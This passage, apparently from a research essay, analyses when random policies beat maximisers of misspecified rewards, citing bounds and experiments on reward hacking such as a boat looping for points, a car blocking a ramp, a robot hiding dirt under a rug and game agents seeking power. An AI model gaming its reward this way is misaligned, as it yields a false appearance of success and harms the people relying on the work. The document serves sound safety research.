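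The number of states did not significantly affect the size of the drop. Karwowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem will persist in more realistic environments. But they tested it on networks with random transitions, where any action can lead almost anywhere, so adding states doesn't create distant regions or long routes as enlarging a building or a city would.

They don't report how often the final policy was worse than the random one. But a run that ends below its starting point must have dropped from a peak at least as high as that point. True reward dropped from a peak in 19.3% of cases, so at most that share ended below the nearly random policy they started from, and the true figure is probably much lower. Stopping early enough to rule out any drop reduced true reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment and training method. A run that stopped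 this early was at least as good as its starting point, so full optimisation must usually have ended well above that starting point.

A simple model suggests why random errors seldom make a maximiser do worse than a random policy. Suppose an agent faces one or more equally important choices, each between two actions. The actions' differences in true reward and in proxy reward follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The maximiser then picks the worse action in a third of the choices, so with only one choice it does worse than a coin toss a third of the time. With ten choices, its total falls below the random policy's only about 8% of the time, and with 50 about 0.1% of the time, because its gains and losses average out.

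No such averaging happens in the three-state environment, because the maximiser spends all its time in the one state that the proxy overrates. It does far worse there, even though the proxy and true rewards are only 8 degrees apart instead of 60. The frequency of drops among random proxies is therefore a poor guide to proxies that overrate states where an agent can stay.

### Reward hacking as falling below a base policy

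Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as an optimised policy getting less true reward than the base policy. This definition matches the comparison with random behaviour more closely, because if the base policy is uniformly random, hacking means that the optimised policy is worse than random. The definition also requires the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes functions that nobody would use as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

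*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under this definition, a misranked pair of policies matters only if it consists of the optimised policy and the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how an optimised policy compares with the base policy:

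(gain in true return) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, per step. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, puts them on a common scale. The term under the square root is the penalty for leaving familiar ground. Its first factor, 1 − r², is zero if the correlation is perfect. The second, χ², measures how far the optimised policy's visits differ from those of the base policy:

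χ² = Σ μ_optimised² / μ_base − 1.

χ² is zero if the optimised policy visits everything as often as the base policy does, and it grows quickly if the optimised policy spends a lot of time where the base policy rarely goes. If the optimised policy goes somewhere the base policy never goes, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The proof splits the proxy reward, on the common scale, into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Any proxy gain beyond what the remainder can supply must come from the true reward, and dividing that excess by r gives the guaranteed gain in true reward. A weaker correlation never improves this guarantee, because although it increases the factor 1/r, it also increases the penalty subtracted for the remainder,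 and the second effect is always at least as large.

In the three-state environment, with the random policy as the base, the bound separates the good policy from the bad one. "Always move" visits the states in nearly the same proportions as the random policy, so χ² is only 0.03. Its proxy return is 0.57 higher than the random policy's, and the bound guarantees that its true return is at least 0.46 higher. The actual gain in true return is also 0.57.

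"Prepare for ever" spends 16.5 times as much of its time preparing as the random policy does, which makes χ² equal to 15.5. Its proxy gain is larger, at 1.27, but the penalty outweighs it. Under the bound, true return could fall by as much as 1.56, and it falls by 1.55. So a policy can do far worse than random despite a correlation of 0.98 if it concentrates on a rarely visited state. A negative bound is only a warning, because the policy may still do better than the base.

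The bound depends on which states a policy visits, and two policies can choose similar actions but reach very different states. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy penalises the cost of insulin. The two policies look alike at any one moment, but the small differences build up over time and the patient's glucose level leaves the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting how far the action probabilities differ can't, in general, give a similar guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the correlation condition and trains against the worst true reward that the condition permits.

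### Which small errors are safe

These results are consistent with the bound from the gridworld, where a maximiser loses at most 2ε per step if the error in every state is at most ε. Eric Langlois (2018), in *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, derives this bound for decisions over time and shows that it doesn't require a limit on every error. The maximiser's loss compared with the best policy is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the states that the best policy visits, plus the amount by which it overrates the states that the maximiser visits. Errors in other states don't add to this limit. Langlois therefore suggests that designers who are unsure about a state set its reward too low rather than too high.

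The same reasoning works with any policy in place of the best one. Against the random policy, the maximiser's exact loss is

(overrating of its own visits) − (overrating of the random policy's visits) − (its lead in proxy return).

This gives 3 − 0.18 − 1.27 = 1.55 for "prepare for ever". The proxy's error is small under the random policy but is the full 3 at every step under the maximiser.

The bound guarantees that the maximiser beats the random policy in this environment only if every error is below 0.29, half the gap between the best return and the random one. The average error over the random policy's visits is only 0.18, but the error is 3 in a state that the policy rarely visits, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Because those visits are rare, the average error and the correlation of 0.98 both give that state little weight.

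In a reply to Langlois, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that designers can more realistically hope for a small average error over the plans people might think up than for a small error everywhere. A maximiser may seek out the few plans with large errors, so a small average error does not guarantee a small error on the plan it chooses. Langlois similarly argues that giving the wrong value to the right things does little damage, while giving a high value to the wrong things does a lot.

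Karwowski and colleagues met the same objection in response to their blog post, also titled *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". In the usual examples, such as the cobra bounty, the proxy stops being even roughly right once behaviour changes. A co-author of the paper answered that the angle between rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards that look close under ordinary behaviour may be far apart by angle. That answer covers many cases, but in the three-state environment the rewards are close by angle too. How small the angle has to be depends on the shape of the solid.

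In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a learned reward guarantees low worst-case regret if its expected error on test data is low enough. How low the error must be depends on how often the data includes the rarest states. For any fixed level of expected test error, some data distributions still allow a maximiser to have high regret.

In the three-state environment, the random policy spends at least 1/33 of its time in each state, so no single error can be more than 33 times the average. An average error below about 0.009 would guarantee that the maximiser beats the random policy. If moves from waiting to preparing succeeded a tenth as often, the random policy would spend less time outside the waiting state and the possible gain would shrink. The average error would have to be about 80 times smaller for the same guarantee.

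## How the layout and size of the environment decide whether random behaviour is safe

A more complex environment can make random behaviour either safer or more dangerous, depending on what makes it complex. Random behaviour is safer when the exploit takes a longer sequence of actions, but usually more dangerous when damage can't be undone. Adding more states or fragile objects can have either effect.

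### More states

Extra states make random behaviour safer mainly if they put harm farther away. In the endless corridor from the first section, a random walk takes 10,000 steps on average to get 100 cells from its starting point, while a maximiser takes 100. A random agent is therefore unlikely to reach a cliff 100 cells away for a long time, but a maximiser will go straight there if its proxy reward overrates the cliff edge.

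Adding states doesn't keep a random agent away from harm if the states are all close by. In the random networks that Karwowski and colleagues generated, a random agent may reach a harmful state on its first step. Extra states then only reduce the share of time it spends in that state. If it visits 512 states equally often, it spends 1/512 of its time in each.

In a larger environment, a random policy visits both good and bad states less often. On a much larger version of the gridworld with one goal and one falsely rewarded square, a random walk would hardly ever visit either. It would earn about 0.1 per step, the value of an empty square, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 on the original board. A maximiser that settled on the false square would still earn nothing, so the random walk would beat it by about the same margin on both boards.

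### Harm that takes a long sequence of actions

Suppose a robot can do serious harm only by taking ten particular actions in the right order, with four options at each step. Ten random actions match that sequence with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A maximiser capable of finding the sequence will follow it whenever its proxy rewards the result. Everitt and colleagues suggest that tampering with a reward sensor may be this kind of harm, because it may require very deliberate sequences of actions.

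An agent that runs for a long time makes many attempts, and its chance of completing the sequence depends on what a wrong action does. The table gives the calculated average number of steps a random agent needs to complete a sequence of ten correct actions, each chosen from four options.

| Effect of a wrong action | Average steps to complete the sequence |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One of the three wrong options undoes a step, the others do nothing | 220 |
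| Every wrong option undoes a step | 177,000 |
| Every wrong option undoes all progress | 1.4 million |

Random behaviour gives strong protection only when the harm requires a sequence of actions that is easy to spoil, such as opening a combination lock rather than walking to the far side of a room. Even in the last row, a random agent would have about an even chance of doing the harm if it ran for a million steps, as the agents in the corrupt-reward experiment did.

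Everitt and colleagues prove a general upper limit on how long a random walk takes to reach a state, and the limit grows exponentially with distance. For opposite corners of their 25-square board, the limit is nearly five trillion steps, but the true average is about 134 because a wrong move sets the walk back only a step or two.

A random agent is just as unlikely to complete a valuable task that takes ten exact actions. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so its true return is almost the same as if it had done nothing. The maximiser then does better than the random agent if the proxy leads it to the task, and worse if the proxy leads it to the harm.

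Harm may also be much easier to cause than the task is to complete. If it takes only three exact actions, a random agent causes it once in 64 attempts on average, which is 16,384 times as often as it completes the ten-action task. *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) trains robots using the observation that, for many tasks, destroying a scene is much easier than creating it. The robot starts from a finished scene, such as a bottle with its cap screwed on, and disturbs it at random. Played backwards, a recording of this shows how to get from a disturbed scene to a finished one. For the same reason, a random agent in a tidy room is more likely to make a mess than to do anything useful.

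### Traps

Suppose each random action has a 1% chance of sending the agent into a trap, such as a stairwell that a wheeled robot can't climb out of. The chance of avoiding the trap for t steps is 0.99ᵗ, which is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. Over a 500-step run, the random agent is active for about 99 steps on average.

A maximiser whose proxy heavily penalises the trap stays out of it for all 500 steps. If neither agent earns anything in the trap, the maximiser has the higher true return as long as it earns more than a fifth as much per step as the random agent earns per active step. This can hold even if its proxy is badly wrong about everything else.

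If the proxy has no term for the trap, whether a maximiser avoids it depends on how the trap affects the rest of the score. A maximiser that collects proxy reward at every step avoids anything that would stop it from collecting more. But if the proxy deducts a point for every step and the agent can't reach its goal, the agent scores highest by entering a trap that ends the run.

An optimiser also has to learn where the trap is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an island on which a robot must reach a goal without entering the water, which would break it. Two learning algorithms solved the problem, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. This is harmless in a simulator, where the robot can start again. An agent that learned in the real world would need to know about the water beforehand, because it explores almost at random early in training.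 Exploration remains risky later in training. If one action in ten is still random and each random action has a 1% chance of ending in the trap, the agent has a 61% chance of avoiding it for 500 steps.

### Damage that an agent can undo

In Cliff Walking, a standard test problem used in *Learning to Undo* (2025), falling off the cliff brings a large penalty, but the agent can try again. The grid has four rows and twelve columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right corner, and the cliff on the ten squares between them. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. A fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The best policy walks around the cliff in 13 steps, for a total reward of −13.

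By calculation, a random walk on this grid would fall about 595 times and take about 6,450 steps before reaching the goal, for a total reward of roughly −65,000. It finishes eventually because it can start again after each fall. If the first fall were final, it would reach the goal in only about one attempt in 600.

A maximiser can do better or worse than the random walk, depending on the error in its proxy. If the designers forgot the penalty of 100 for a fall, the maximiser would still walk around the cliff, because a fall wastes time. If they instead gave 1 point for each cliff square, it would step off the cliff every time it returned to the start. It would then lose 100 per step on the true reward, compared with about 10 for the random walk.

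Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give a limit on how much a reversible change can cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and shrink by a factor γ with each step of delay. If the agent can be certain of undoing a change in k steps, the change lowers the best total reward it can still achieve by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.97, the loss from a change is at most 1 if the agent can undo it in one step, 8.8 if undoing it takes ten steps, and 33.3 if the agent can never undo it. These limits apply whatever the true reward is, so they hold even if the designers don't know what they left out of the reward they specified.

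Random behaviour does little lasting harm in a reversible environment if whoever acts next knows what to aim for. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an agent that learns the true reward only after a delay. Its expected true return is the reward it collects during the delay plus the most it can collect afterwards from the state it has reached. In a reversible environment, an agent that acts randomly during the delay mostly loses the first part. If it has broken something for good, the second part falls too, however well it acts afterwards.

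Some irreversible changes are necessary to complete a task. In one of the puzzles in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the agent has to collect coins, which disappear when it picks them up, so an agent that refused to do anything irreversible would never finish. The agent can also push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them, and only this second change is a side effect.

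### When most actions lead to the false reward

Everitt and colleagues give an example in which random actions fail even though the environment has no trap. The agent has n actions. The first leads to a state where the observed and true rewards are both just under 1. All the others lead to a state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0.

A maximiser goes to the false state and earns nothing. With n actions, a uniformly random agent finds the good state once in n steps, so it earns about 0.1 per step with ten actions and 0.01 with a hundred. It still beats the maximiser, but the advantage is negligible when there are many actions. A maximiser that explores a tenth of the time earns even less than the random agent, about 0.001 per step with a hundred actions.

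Small changes to the example make random behaviour look worse. If the false state had a true reward of −1, the random agent with a hundred actions would earn −0.98, almost as bad as the maximiser's −1. If the false state had a misspecified reward of 0.8, the maximiser would go to the good state and earn almost 1 per step, while the random agent would still earn 0.01.

An agent that chose evenly between the two states, instead of between actions, would be just as random and would earn almost 0.5. When many actions lead to the same state, choosing actions at random reaches that state more often. The distinction hardly matters on the 25-square board, because random moves visit every square about equally often.

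### A cleaning robot that can hide the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes an environment in which cheating is much easier than cleaning. A robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It has six actions: four moves, vacuuming and covering. Covering hides a patch of dirt under a rug in a single action. To remove the dirt, the robot must vacuum it up, carry it to the bin and empty it there, one load at a time.

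The proxy reward is a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. It leaves out the bin, so the untouched grid reads 20 and the highest possible reading is 24. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin. Osei trained a deep Q-network on the sensor for 500 episodes of 40 steps each. The final policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 in truth. It covered two patches and delivered nothing. (The published figures don't quite agree, since a reading of 23 implies a gain of three, while Osei's separate tally gives a gain of two.)

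A robot that did nothing would also get a true reward of 0, so the trained agent was no worse by this measure. But the trained agent probably left the room in a worse state, because the environment has no action for lifting a rug, so the dirt hidden under it can't be removed.

Osei did not test a random agent, but the rules allow a rough estimate of how one would do. If the robot is two squares from a patch of dirt and the bin is three squares farther on, the shortest delivery takes seven actions. The chance of choosing that sequence at random is one in 279,936. A random robot's chance of making a delivery during an episode is far better, because it has 40 steps and can take many routes, including detours. If it wanders fairly evenly over the grid, it should make about one delivery every 20 episodes, or more often if some of the dirt is close to the bin. It should also cover about one patch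 every two episodes and end with a sensor reading of about 21.

The random agent would therefore beat the trained one, but only by about 0.05 deliveries per episode, and in most episodes both would score 0. The gap would be wider if the true reward deducted a point for each hidden patch. The trained agent would then score −2 and the random agent around −0.5, while a robot that did nothing would beat both by scoring 0.

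The ease of hiding dirt also affected what the optimiser learned. Osei describes hiding as "trivially reachable by random exploration", whereas a learner is unlikely to discover the full delivery sequence before its exploration fades. The sensor rewarded the two methods almost equally. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while one that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The simple bin policy thus did far better than the trained agent is known to have done, though on different layouts. A second trained agent, which saw demonstrations of proper cleaning and lost points for hiding or abandoning dirt, made two deliveries and hid nothing.

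### More things to damage

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicts that harmful side effects will tend to multiply in complex environments. The chance of breaking something grows with the number of objects. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking each object, it breaks at least one of ten objects about 10% of the time and at least one of a hundred about 63% of the time.

A random agent can do more damage than an optimiser. Suppose vases stand at random places on a five-by-five board, and an agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one. A maximiser that ignores vases takes eight steps and passes over seven squares. A random agent takes 134 steps on average and covers most of the board, so it breaks more vases. The maximiser is more dangerous if breaking things raises its score, for example when a good missing from the proxy competes for resources with the goods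 the proxy rewards.

The best measurements come from SafeLife, a game built to test side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) places an agent on a 26×26 grid with patterns of living cells, which grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for building patterns in some places or removing red ones in others. Its reward ignores the green patterns, which are often fragile. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been had the agent done nothing. Inaction therefore scores 0, and the results below are fractions of the maximum possible damage.

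On levels with no random elements, agents trained only on the reward scored 0.35 when building patterns and 0.27 when removing them. They scored 0.62 on levels where they only had to find the exit. All of them did much more damage than doing nothing, but agents at the start of training, which act almost at random, did even more. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals. Further training made the agents more efficient but did not make them safer.

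Wainwright and Eckersley give no side-effect score for a purely random agent. Some of the early improvement may reflect shorter episodes, since a trained agent removed its patterns and left after 69 steps on average, while an agent that got stuck could stay for 1,000. But the extra damage done in a longer episode is also part of the harm of acting at random. They note that a completely random agent can finish the removal task given enough time, and it would keep disturbing the green patterns until it did.

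The exit levels are further evidence that aimless behaviour isn't safe. Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a small penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. With the smallest penalty, the share of levels completed dropped from 64% to 6.7%, and the average time spent in a level doubled to 968 steps. Damage to green cells was 0.65 with the penalty and 0.62 without it. These agents were not random, but they rarely reached the exit and still did as much damage as the agents trained without the penalty.

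Turner and colleagues' 2020 experiments used a different penalty in the same game, called attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|,

where Q is the total reward that the agent could go on to collect under some unrelated, randomly generated goal. An action costs more if it changes the agent's ability to pursue that goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. λ sets the size of the penalty.

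On the easiest building task, the penalised agent caused 28% as many side effects as an agent trained on the game's reward alone. The figure was 63% on a building task with more green cells, 39% on one where new cells appeared at random, and about 75% on the removal task. The penalised agent also collected 11% more reward on the task with random new cells. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving, so it did no damage but also did none of the task.

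### When doing nothing is safe and random action is not

Doing nothing is safer than acting at random when the surroundings stay in good order on their own but are easy to disturb, like the green patterns in SafeLife or a shelf of vases. Random action does little harm when nothing within reach is fragile or when mistakes are easy to reverse.

Safety and true reward can differ in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. Each gridworld has a visible reward and a hidden performance score, which serves as the true reward. Leike and colleagues describe doing nothing as safe in all of their environments, but point out that it may score lower than achieving the goal unsafely. They report no scores for a random agent.

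In one environment, the agent must move a box out of the way to reach a goal worth 50 points. Each step loses the agent 1 point, and its performance score drops by a further 10 if the box ends up in a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. A careless maximiser that reaches the goal in k steps and leaves the box in the corner scores 40 − k. An agent that stands still for the full 100 steps scores −100. A random agent may also push the box into the corner, and it would score −50 at best if it took all 100 steps to reach the goal. The careless maximiser therefore scores higher than an agent that does nothing, and almost certainly higher than a random agent.

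The results are closer in a boat race, where the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters a marked tile clockwise, but the performance score measures its progress around the track. Trained agents went back and forth over the same tile, collecting points without making progress. On a track one cell wide, a random agent is as likely to step clockwise as anticlockwise, so its expected progress is zero, the same as for the trained agent and an agent that does nothing.

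Random movement helps in a tomato garden where the agent waters plants by walking over them, because it waters some by accident. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The trained agents learned to wear a bucket on their heads, which makes every plant look watered. If an agent wore the bucket from the start, only about 5% of the plants watered at the beginning would stay wet for all 100 steps. A random walk should do better than either the bucket-wearer or an agent that never moves.

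Doing nothing and steering at random are both unsafe in a moving car. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that an agent that treats inaction as harmless may let go of the wheel.

Trying to preserve the starting state of a changing environment can be worse than doing nothing, because it takes constant intervention. On SafeLife levels where yellow cells appear at random, agents trained to remove red patterns had a disturbance score of 0.09 for the yellow cells, about what chance alone would produce. When the agents were also penalised for departures from the starting state, the score rose to 0.91 because they destroyed new yellow cells as they appeared.

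The table shows how each feature affects the two sides of the comparison.

| Feature of the environment | Random policy | Maximiser of a misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is far from the start | Takes a long time to reach it | Goes straight there if the proxy overrates it |
| Harm takes a long, easily spoiled sequence of actions | Hardly ever does it | Does it if the proxy rewards it and the agent can find the sequence |
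| Useful work takes such a sequence | Hardly ever completes it | Completes it if the proxy rewards it |
| Most actions lead to a falsely rewarded state | Spends most of its time there | Stays there if that state has the highest proxy reward, otherwise avoids it |
| Irreversible traps are common | Falls into one sooner or later | Avoids them if the proxy penalises them and it has learned where they are |
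| Mistakes are quick and cheap to undo | Loses little more than time | Can still do lasting harm by repeating a rewarded mistake |
| Many fragile objects | Breaks more the longer it wanders | Breaks those in its way, and others if that raises the proxy |
| Surroundings get worse without attention | May help a little by accident | Helps only if the proxy rewards real improvement |

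## Measured comparisons in simulators, games and language-model agents

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players generally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it circled there, timing its movement to hit each target as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

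Judged by the true goal, a boat that finishes the course slowly and with a low score still does better than one that circles in the lagoon and never finishes. A simple policy of following the course would therefore beat the trained agent. So would an agent that copied human players, since nearly all of them try to complete the course. Learning from such demonstrations is one of the remedies that OpenAI suggests. A boat steered at random would be very unlikely to finish, so it would probably tie with the trained agent on races completed.

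### Stronger agents with lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran controlled experiments with nine proxy rewards in four environments: simulators of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and a diabetic patient's glucose level, and the Atari game Riverraid. Four proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Another four measured something related to the goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. The ninth measured speed only near the point where cars join the highway.

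They also varied how capable the agents were, mostly by changing the size of the neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. In separate tests they changed the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

As the networks grew, true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, a self-driving car must merge onto a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks merged the car, slightly slowing the vehicles already on the highway. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, the exploit described in the first section. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the people in that car were stuck.

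In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political damage from restricting people who could see few signs of infection.

Greater capability sometimes raised the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Under another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, true reward rose early in training and then fell. In the traffic simulator, finer control of the car lowered true reward but left the proxy return roughly unchanged, so the drop could not have been detected from the proxy return alone.

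The weak agents in these comparisons had all trained on the proxy, so none was a random policy, and some very small networks were competent. Pan and colleagues' test for detecting misbehaviour needed a trusted policy with acceptable true reward for each task. For the task with average speed as the proxy, they chose a network with one hidden layer of four units. In the same test, one author labelled 38 of 74 policies "problematic", judging each by its true reward relative to the other policies. A problematic policy was therefore worse than other trained policies, but might still have been better than a random one.

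Pan and colleagues saved copies of their agents from the first 1% of training, when behaviour would have been closer to random. They used these copies to measure the correlation between proxy and true reward, but not as a baseline for true reward. The correlation was usually positive in the early copies, and lower but still high in the trained agents. The experiments show that a more capable agent can earn less true reward than a less capable one, but not how either compares with random behaviour.

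When an agent explores heavily, the start of training can provide a rough random baseline. Osei's cleaning robot, which learned to hide dirt under a rug, chose all its actions at random at first, and the random share fell steadily to 5% over 300 episodes. Its true reward stayed near zero throughout. This fits the earlier estimate for a random robot, whose occasional deliveries would hardly show on a training curve.

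### Optimisers and simple policies in the same simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues compared optimisers with a base policy, which Pan and colleagues had not done. They used the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, the tomato garden in which a robot can make every plant look watered, and a language model. In each environment, they trained an optimiser on the proxy without regularisation. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, including among negative numbers.

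| Environment | Base policy | Base policy's return | Proxy optimiser's return | Return after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Imitates a standard model of human driving | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | Imitates a feedback rule for giving insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
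| Tomato garden | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model | Fine-tuned on example answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | – |

The proxy optimiser earned less true reward than the base policy in every case. In the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, its training started from the base policy, so the drop measures the damage done by optimising the proxy. The language model's result is equivalent to best-of-n selection doing worse than a single draw. The language model's proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward.

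The size of each loss is easier to judge when compared with the gain from training on the true reward, with both measured relative to the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the proxy optimiser's loss was about 41 times that gain. The ratio was 18 for glucose, 1.8 for the epidemic and 1.3 for the tomato garden. The traffic ratio is so large partly because commuting times keep growing for as long as the car blocks the ramp, so a longer simulation would produce a greater loss.

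Whether an agent has done badly also depends on which reward counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues' glucose experiment used the cost of treatment to the patient as the true reward and the risk to health as the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues took the patient's health as the true reward and used the cost of insulin as the proxy. An agent that gives generous doses could look like a failure in the earlier experiment and a success in the later one.

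None of these base policies is uniformly random, and most are competent. A random policy might do better or worse than the proxy optimiser. On the highway ramp, a car that accelerated and braked at random would probably leave the ramp eventually, unless it crashed, which might be enough to beat a car that never moves. Random doses of insulin would be much more dangerous, since either too much or too little can kill a patient.

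The base policies that beat the unrestrained optimisers are not especially hard to beat. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* compares these policies with optimisers trained to stay close to them. The test drew 1,000 possible true rewards for each of several levels of correlation between proxy and true reward. In both the traffic and epidemic simulators, the base policy had the lowest average return at every level.

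### A random player in ten text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games. In each scene the player reads a passage and picks one of the listed actions. Annotations mark unethical actions, such as those involving deception, theft or killing. One agent picked actions at random, and another had trained on each game for 50,000 steps to collect as many points as possible. Points are the proxy, and they don't measure how ethically the player earns them.

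The table gives points as a percentage of those available. The next three columns are scaled so that random play averages 100. Power-seeking covers gains in physical power, money and influence over others, and disutility counts actions that reduce other characters' well-being. The last column divides the violations column by the points column.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Disutility | Violations per point |
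|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Trained on points | 29.67 | 162 | 164 | 177 | 5.5 |
| Trained on points with a penalty for harm | 27.65 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 3.8 |
| Language model | 12.84 | 104 | 101 | 98 | 8.1 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.39 | 97 | 99 | 101 | 7.8 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 66 | 6.3 |

Over a whole playthrough, the random player does less harm than the trained agent on all three measures (violations, power-seeking and disutility), but it also earns far fewer points. Per point, it does more harm on all three, with about 8.3 violations compared with 5.5 for the trained agent. The corresponding figures are 8.3 and 5.5 for power-seeking, and 8.3 and 6.0 for disutility.

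Neither ranking settles which agent is better, because that depends on how much the points are worth compared with the harm. Suppose the harm in an average random playthrough is as bad as losing h percentage points of score. Using the figures for ethical violations, the two agents' net values are

random: 11.98 − h

trained: 29.67 − 1.62h.

The trained agent has the higher net value as long as h is below about 28.5. Not playing has a net value of zero, the baseline that Marklund and colleagues propose. Random play falls below zero once h passes 12, and the trained agent does once h passes 18.3. So whenever random play beats the trained agent, not playing is better than either.

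Between 12 and 18.3, only the trained agent is worth having, because an agent with fewer violations per point remains worthwhile when harm is weighted more heavily. Violations per point don't show which agent has the higher net value. The oracle in the table uses the games' annotations to avoid one kind of violation at a time, and its figures are averages over the kinds. It commits about half as many violations as the trained agent but earns so few points that it has more violations per point. Someone who wanted to limit harm would clearly prefer the oracle.

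Most of the trained agent's extra violations were unnecessary for scoring well. When training included a penalty for actions that a classifier judged harmful, the agent kept 93% of its points and went from committing 62% more violations than random play to 6% more.

The language-model agents did about as well as the random player on every overall measure. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

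### Progress and episode length

Violations add up over a playthrough, so an agent that keeps the story going for longer has more chances to commit them. If the trained agent's playthroughs had 62% more scenes than random ones, with the same rate of violations per scene, length alone would explain the whole increase in violations. Every type of violation would then tend to rise by about the same proportion, but spying rose by 30% and stealing by 34%, while non-physical harm rose by 85% and trespassing by 97%. The trained agent may have chosen particular kinds of harm because they earned points. But getting further into the story could produce the same pattern, since later scenes may offer more opportunities to trespass than to spy.

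An earlier set of games shows more clearly how much progress matters. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the source code of 25 Infocom text adventures, mostly from the 1980s, and rated the severity of each immoral action from 1 to 3. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of its actions that harm others during an episode. Its progress is the percentage of the remaining points that it collects.

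These games accept typed commands instead of offering a list of actions, and most random strings of words would do nothing. A language model trained on records of people playing other text games therefore proposes sensible commands, and the "random" agent picks among them using a network with random weights. The trained agent picks from the same kind of proposals using a network that has learned which commands earn points, so the random agent is closer to a sample from a competent base policy than to someone pressing keys at random.

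| Agent | Immorality | Progress (%) | Immorality per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| Hand-written heuristics | 2.59 | 0.88 | 2.96 |
| Trained on points | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Trained, with a filter against immoral commands | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The ten games in MACHIAVELLI show the same pattern. The trained agent does 14% more harm than the random one but makes over four times as much progress. Its immorality per unit of progress is 73% lower.

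Human experts have by far the highest total immorality and by far the lowest rate. Their routes lead directly to the maximum score and include few unnecessary immoral actions, yet they contain five times as much immorality as the random agent's play. Some of this immorality comes with winning the games, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions on the experts' routes were immoral. An agent can therefore have a low total simply because it made little progress.

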